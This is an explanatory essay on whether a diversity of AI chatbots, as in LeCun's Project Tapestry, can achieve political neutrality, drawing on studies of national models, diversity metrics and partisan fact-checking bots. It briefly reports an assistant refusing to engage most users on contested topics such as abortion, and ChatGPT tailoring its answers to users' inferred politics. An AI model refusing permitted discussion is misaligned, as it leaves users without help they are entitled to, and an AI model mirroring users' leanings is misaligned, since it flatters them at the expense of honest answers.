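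The AI Alliance hopes to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a very large one from the summer of 2027, if it can find the money and computing power. Its technical website also mentions starting from an existing open-weight model. If the best of those are Chinese, as LeCun says, the project's model could inherit some of the political guidance that Swedish researchers found hard to remove from Chinese models.

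When asked at VivaTech when Tapestry would happen, LeCun pointed to existing national models, including India's BharatGen, the United Arab Emirates' K2 and a Swiss model from the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. The developers of the Swiss model, Apertus, joined Tapestry's founding workshop, according to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*. So the West has open models, though LeCun may not consider any of them strong enough to compete with the Chinese ones.

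### Choosing a model or adjusting one

People can already get different answers from a single chatbot by changing its settings. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT's custom instructions and its memory of earlier conversations to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred. Without such statements, its answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

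This is what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, in which a model mirrors each user's leanings. It gives users less independence than LeCun's proposal, because OpenAI still decides what counts as a conservative answer and can change that for everybody overnight. People can also change ChatGPT's answers unintentionally through its memory.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several assistants with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. On contested topics such as abortion and Catalan independence, the assistants behaved very differently from one another. Claude refused to engage with most users. It engaged more with conservatives but did not adopt their views. According to the audit, a system's political alignment can also change between versions without notice. A group that has downloaded an open-weight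 model can keep using the old version, but someone who has only adjusted the settings of a company's chatbot usually can't.

Adjusting a model is much easier, though, and can be effective. The Polarization Research Lab's instruction to be neutral noticeably reduced the slant that Americans saw. But if ChatGPT left out the same fact under every setting, a user would need a different source to notice the omission.

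### Measuring diversity across models

Fisher and colleagues call LeCun's kind of arrangement "neutrality through diversity". They trace the idea to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that the best ideas win when ideas compete. They count a set of n models as approximately neutral if the models' answers vary enough:

Var(M₁(x), M₂(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k

Here x is a question, M₁(x) is the first model's answer, and k is a threshold that someone has to choose. Var is the variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. To calculate it, a researcher first has to turn each answer into a number, for example on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Three imaginary sets of five models show what the measure can and cannot detect:

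| Positions of the five models | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.0008 |
| −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| −0.63, −0.63, 0, 0.63, 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |

The first set offers five brands but hardly any choice, since every model is moderately right-wing. The second offers a real range, and its variance is 400 times as large. The third has the same variance as the second, although four of its five models belong to two opposing camps. Variance also doesn't measure where the middle is. Adding 0.2 to every position in the second set would move all five models to the right but leave the variance at 0.32.

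Variance also doesn't measure whether any of the answers is true. Suppose five models date the first crewed moon landing to 1965, 1967, 1969, 1971 and 1973. The variance is 8, and four of the models are wrong. If all five answered 1969, the variance would be zero and nobody would need a different model. High variance is desirable only on questions that people can reasonably answer differently, so anyone using it as a measure must first separate questions of value from questions of fact.

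### Do national models have national values?

LeCun's proposal assumes that further training can give a model different values. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested this on six models that developers had adapted for India and six that were not meant for any one country. They took 94 questions from an international opinion survey on which Indians and Americans gave different answers, and compared each model's answers with those of both populations:

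tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity of India to US)

A tilt of 1 means that the model's answers lean as far towards Indians' as the questions allow, and −1 means that they lean as far towards Americans'. If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.50 to Indians' and 0.61 to Americans', and the two populations have a similarity of 0.50 to each other, the tilt is −0.11/0.50 = −0.22. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, had this tilt, and it leaned further towards the United States than the French model its developers had started from. The researchers could not run this test on GPT-4o, but none of the other 11 models leaned significantly towards India with the standard prompts. When the questions were translated into Hindi, two of the Indian models had a small but significant lean towards India.

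The method may exaggerate how American the models are. 53 per cent of Indians said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern the country, compared with 17 per cent of Americans. The Indian model Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent. That is far from Indian opinion, but also from American opinion, since only 63 per cent of Americans chose "very bad". A model that nearly always gives one answer will seem closest to whichever country is most united behind that answer. It is also debatable whether an Indian chatbot should favour military rule because about half of Indians do.

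Agarwal and colleagues also tested knowledge, where this difficulty doesn't arise. They compared four Indian models with their base models on 46 questions about Indian customs, and three did slightly or clearly worse after adaptation. In a separate experiment, 115 Indians wrote short pieces about subjects such as their favourite festival. Suggestions from Sarvam-M, like those from GPT-4o, made the writing more Western or more exotic. The researchers blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially in the pretraining data.

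In some other countries, too, people who choose a national model may get one that knows less about their country. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, used questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams:

| Country tested | National model | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% |
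| France | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% |

The comparison puts the Thai model at a disadvantage, since it is a small model based on Llama 3. But people can only choose among models that exist, and a Thai student revising for a history exam would be better off with the American one.

In Project Tapestry's first experiment, training a model further on text from a particular culture changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. A model could therefore match a country's values on a survey and still give the same advice as before on whether to move in with one's elderly parents. The AI Alliance published this result under the heading "What didn't work" and made closing the gap between survey answers and behavior a goal of the next stage.

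Models can still differ in their values. *Same question, different history* (2026) cites research by Buyl and colleagues in which models portrayed contested figures differently depending on who had built them. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o differ widely on China's government, and Grok stood out in the Swedish test. Further training can clearly change a model's stances when the examples directly address them, as in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment on immigration. Teaching a model a country's language, the main aim of many national models, seems to change its stances much less. Even building a model to hold particular political views may not work, since Gab's Arya was built to be conservative but still leaned left in the Washington Post's test.

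### Which models do people choose?

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo let 293 Americans choose between two chatbots to check political headlines. Both ran on GPT-5.1. One was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles and searched left-leaning news sites, while the other had right-leaning instructions and sources. The researchers listed examples of each bot's news outlets, such as The Guardian or Fox News, but did not label the bots liberal or conservative. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning bot, perhaps because they trusted its outlets more.

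Outside experiments, people also seem to sort themselves by politics. X users can ask Grok or another chatbot, Perplexity, to check a post by mentioning the chatbot's account. *@Grok Is This True?* examined 1,671,841 such requests from February to September 2025. Its preliminary finding, cited by He and colleagues, is that Republicans tended to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity.

In both cases, choosing took almost no effort. The experiment made everyone pick a bot, and people on X can reach either account with a few keystrokes. Neither case shows whether people would leave a chatbot that came with their phone or that their employer had paid for. Researchers could test this by giving people a randomly chosen default, letting them switch with one click, and counting how many had switched after a few months.

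A wide range of models does little good if nearly everyone uses the same one. The five models at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.32. But if 80 per cent of people use the model at 0.4 and 5 per cent use each of the others, the answers people receive have a variance of only 0.11. Fisher and colleagues' formula counts every model equally, so its result would be the same however many people used each one.

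### Political camps and false answers

Fridman worried that left-wing and right-wing voters would each have their own model, which would "divide us even more". LeCun replied that there would be limits, as there are to free speech, and returned to his point about minimum guardrails. That doesn't answer the worry, because two models can both be safe and still divide their users.

The experiment by He and colleagues gives a better answer, at least for facts. People mostly chose a bot that shared their politics, but bots that were right raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones among both liberals and conservatives. In an earlier part of the study, 412 people had to use both bots, and a bot's politics made little difference to how much it changed their minds. The exception was true headlines unwelcome to a person's own side, where trust rose less if the person saw the bot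 as politically very distant than if they saw it as moderately distant. A chatbot whose politics are not too far from someone's own may therefore be better at persuading them of an unwelcome fact.

The bots agreed on most facts partly because the researchers required both to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, as well as the partisan news sites. Each bot correctly labelled at least 80 per cent of the true headlines and 85 per cent of the false ones. The study in effect tested models that differ in slant but share a minimum standard of accuracy, and that standard is stricter than the guardrails LeCun proposed.

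The experiment does not show that people would stay equally close on values. Someone who spent ten years asking a socialist chatbot about wages and inheritance might well move further from a neighbour who asked a libertarian one. But a single chatbot that mirrors its users could drive them just as far apart, and less visibly, because with separate models each neighbour could check how the other's chatbot answers.

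A market in chatbots might also reward falsehoods. Holmes's argument assumes that people can recognize the better idea when they meet it, and the same experiment gives reason to doubt that. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after consulting a bot. These are the average changes:

| Headline and bot's verdict | Bots assigned | Bot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the bot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
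| True, but the bot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the bot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the bot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot judged true headlines, a right verdict raised people's trust in them by an average of 0.93 points, and a wrong verdict lowered it by 0.96. If these averages held for less accurate bots, one that labelled 90 per cent of true headlines correctly and the rest as false would raise trust by 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.74 points. A bot that was right half the time would leave trust almost unchanged, and a less accurate one would lower it. Customers who cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong have little reason to switch to a more accurate one.

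People were more resistant when a bot vouched for a false headline. They could also discover some errors later, for instance by missing a train, but political claims seldom get such a direct test. Published accuracy tests would help, as would a legal duty to correct errors, although that duty would be hard to impose on a model that thousands of people have downloaded and altered.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on several scales, along with its training data and the people who tested it. Users could then choose a model whose leanings match their own, or deliberately consult one whose leanings differ. The researchers concede that a government could abuse such labels, for example by requiring companies to report how far a model's answers favor the current leader. Independent organizations could write the labels instead, but they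 usually need companies' cooperation.

### How far the press analogy holds

LeCun compares each model to a newspaper with its own bias. Models share much of their training data, but newspapers also share sources, even though they have their own reporters. Many print the same news agency report under different headlines, and readers still benefit from the differences in which stories the papers select and how they comment on them.

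The analogy is strained because models share so much. The web archive Common Crawl has joined Project Tapestry, and every version built from Tapestry's base model would inherit what that model had learned. Even three corpora chosen for their small overlap had very similar political content. Suppose five models start from one base, and the errors they inherit from it account for three-quarters of the variance in each model's errors. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.75, and by the earlier formula for correlated sources, the five are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.75) = 1.25 independent ones. Asking all five about a fact would therefore be only slightly better than asking one, even though they might offer five political outlooks.

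A newspaper can also correct a shared mistake by sending someone to look. A model that starts from the same base as its rivals needs new evidence to correct one, such as a web search or text that the others lack. This is the best argument for Tapestry, because a partner's unpublished archives could add facts that are missing from the public web. Merging would then spread those facts to every partner, which would make the models more alike but also better, if the facts are correct. The versions that partners build for themselves could still differ in their values.

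Newspapers also publish the same pages for everybody, so rivals can attack a false story on the day it appears. A chatbot's answer usually reaches one person, and the next person may get a different one. The participants in He and colleagues' experiment could choose a bot by its politics because they recognized the newspapers and broadcasters on its list. A new model has no such reputation, and its users can't compare its answers the way readers compare front pages. If developers published their models' answers to a large, regularly changing set of political questions, rival companies and journalists could make some of those comparisons for users.
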